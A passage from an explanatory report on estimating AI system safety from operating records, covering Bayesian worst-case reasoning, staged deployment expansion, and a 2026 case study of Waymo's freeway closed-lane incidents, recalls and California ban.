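| 0.1 | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 0 |

With this prior, confidence after 1,000 winter scenarios and 200 summer ones is 0.85, so the worst case cannot be as high as 0.899. After 10,000 winter scenarios, confidence falls to 0.76, because the extra winter driving favors the second row, in which the car is perfect in winter but dangerous in summer.

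A stronger belief would prevent this. If the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse *whatever* the winter failure rate is, the worst case levels off at about 0.92 as winter evidence grows. Salako and colleagues had already found that similar-looking claims of improvement can support substantially different conclusions. An operator therefore has to state exactly what "no worse" means before reusing any evidence.

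In the example, the season changes while the car's software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so the method does not yet cover the most common change to an AI agent.

### Expanding in stages

Operators often start small and expand if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast this expansion can go. They start with a prior probability that the system is fault-free, then use Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case rule to find how much more the system can be used with at least a 95% chance of no failure.

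| Prior probability of no faults | Further use, as a multiple of past use | Further time with a steadily growing fleet, as a multiple of past time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 5 | 1.45 |
| 0.82 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Suppose the company with the invoice agent is 92% sure that its guard program is fault-free. After 100,000 invoices without an unapproved payment, it can process another 500,000 with at least a 95% chance of no such payment. If those also produce no unapproved payments, the company will have processed 600,000 and can process another 3 million with the same minimum chance.

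The last column is lower because a growing fleet uses up the permitted exposure faster. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time. When the permitted future use is k times past use, the permitted time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the time so far. When k is 5, this multiple is 1.45.

A sudden expansion in deployment shortens the period that the forecast covers. Bishop and colleagues give the example of five vehicles that operate for 24 months without a mishap. If the fleet stays the same size, the forecast covers another 120 months. If ten new vehicles enter service every month, it covers only about 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month afterward keeps the forecast period at 15 months or more. A vendor could use the same calculation to decide how many customers to add before its next review.

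Most of the confidence for the next stage comes from the prior of 92%, to which the clean record adds only three percentage points. A skeptical assessor who starts at 50% can extend use by only a fifth at a time.

The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change and that early use represents later use. Bishop and colleagues point out that one test vehicle cannot sample every region where a future fleet will drive. A single mishap removes all the confidence gained so far. They consider the method suitable for vehicles that do simple jobs in controlled places, such as mines. For cars on public roads, which need frequent updates, they recommend it only for early operation.

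### Waymo in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has one of the longest operating records of any AI system. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Across five metropolitan areas, Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

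An independent study by an insurance industry institute supports the general conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The study did not include highways, and Waymo's own comparison covered only city streets.

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said that "the edge cases are different" on freeways, and an engineering director mentioned construction and police activity as examples (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

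Those conditions soon caused failures, and Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled 3,871 cars in June. The recall listed at least 13 cases of a car entering a closed section of freeway, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). The cars returned to freeways in July, and Waymo expanded its California service area in August (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

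Waymo's cars then began entering closed lanes again, doing so eight more times between October 1 and November 6, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which draws on Waymo's filing with the federal safety regulator. On November 6, Waymo limited where the cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on November 9. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the driverless cars from the state's freeways. It noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

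Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. On November 19 it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the first, which concerned closed freeway lanes, but had already completed the update for the second, which concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. None of the 11 entries into closed lanes that fall caused a collision or an injury.

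The 271 million miles remain strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on city streets, but they are weak evidence about closed freeway lanes, which a car can't enter while driving on a city street. The relevant exposure is the number of freeway closures the cars encountered. Without that number, or at least the freeway mileage, nobody can calculate a failure rate or tell whether the summer's repairs reduced it. Cars are known to have entered closed lanes 13 times before the June recall and 11 times in the fall, but the service had also grown.

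Crash statistics could not have exposed the problem either. *Data* (2026), an Arizona newspaper article, reports that federal crash data contained no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, although the recall counted six entries there. The cars had not hit anything, so their failures did not appear in the crash data.

The three entries on November 9 were early evidence that the first restriction had not worked. At the earlier rate of eight in 37 days, Waymo would have expected about 0.6 entries in the next three days. The three entries may not be independent, because the cars share the same software and several may have met the same closure, but they still give no sign that the restriction worked.

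Waymo's school bus violations also show that a repair doesn't prove improvement. The company updated its software in late 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations now under federal investigation happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

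California will keep the freeway ban until Waymo shows that its corrections work. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without an entry. If it changed the software again partway through, it would have to justify counting the earlier encounters.
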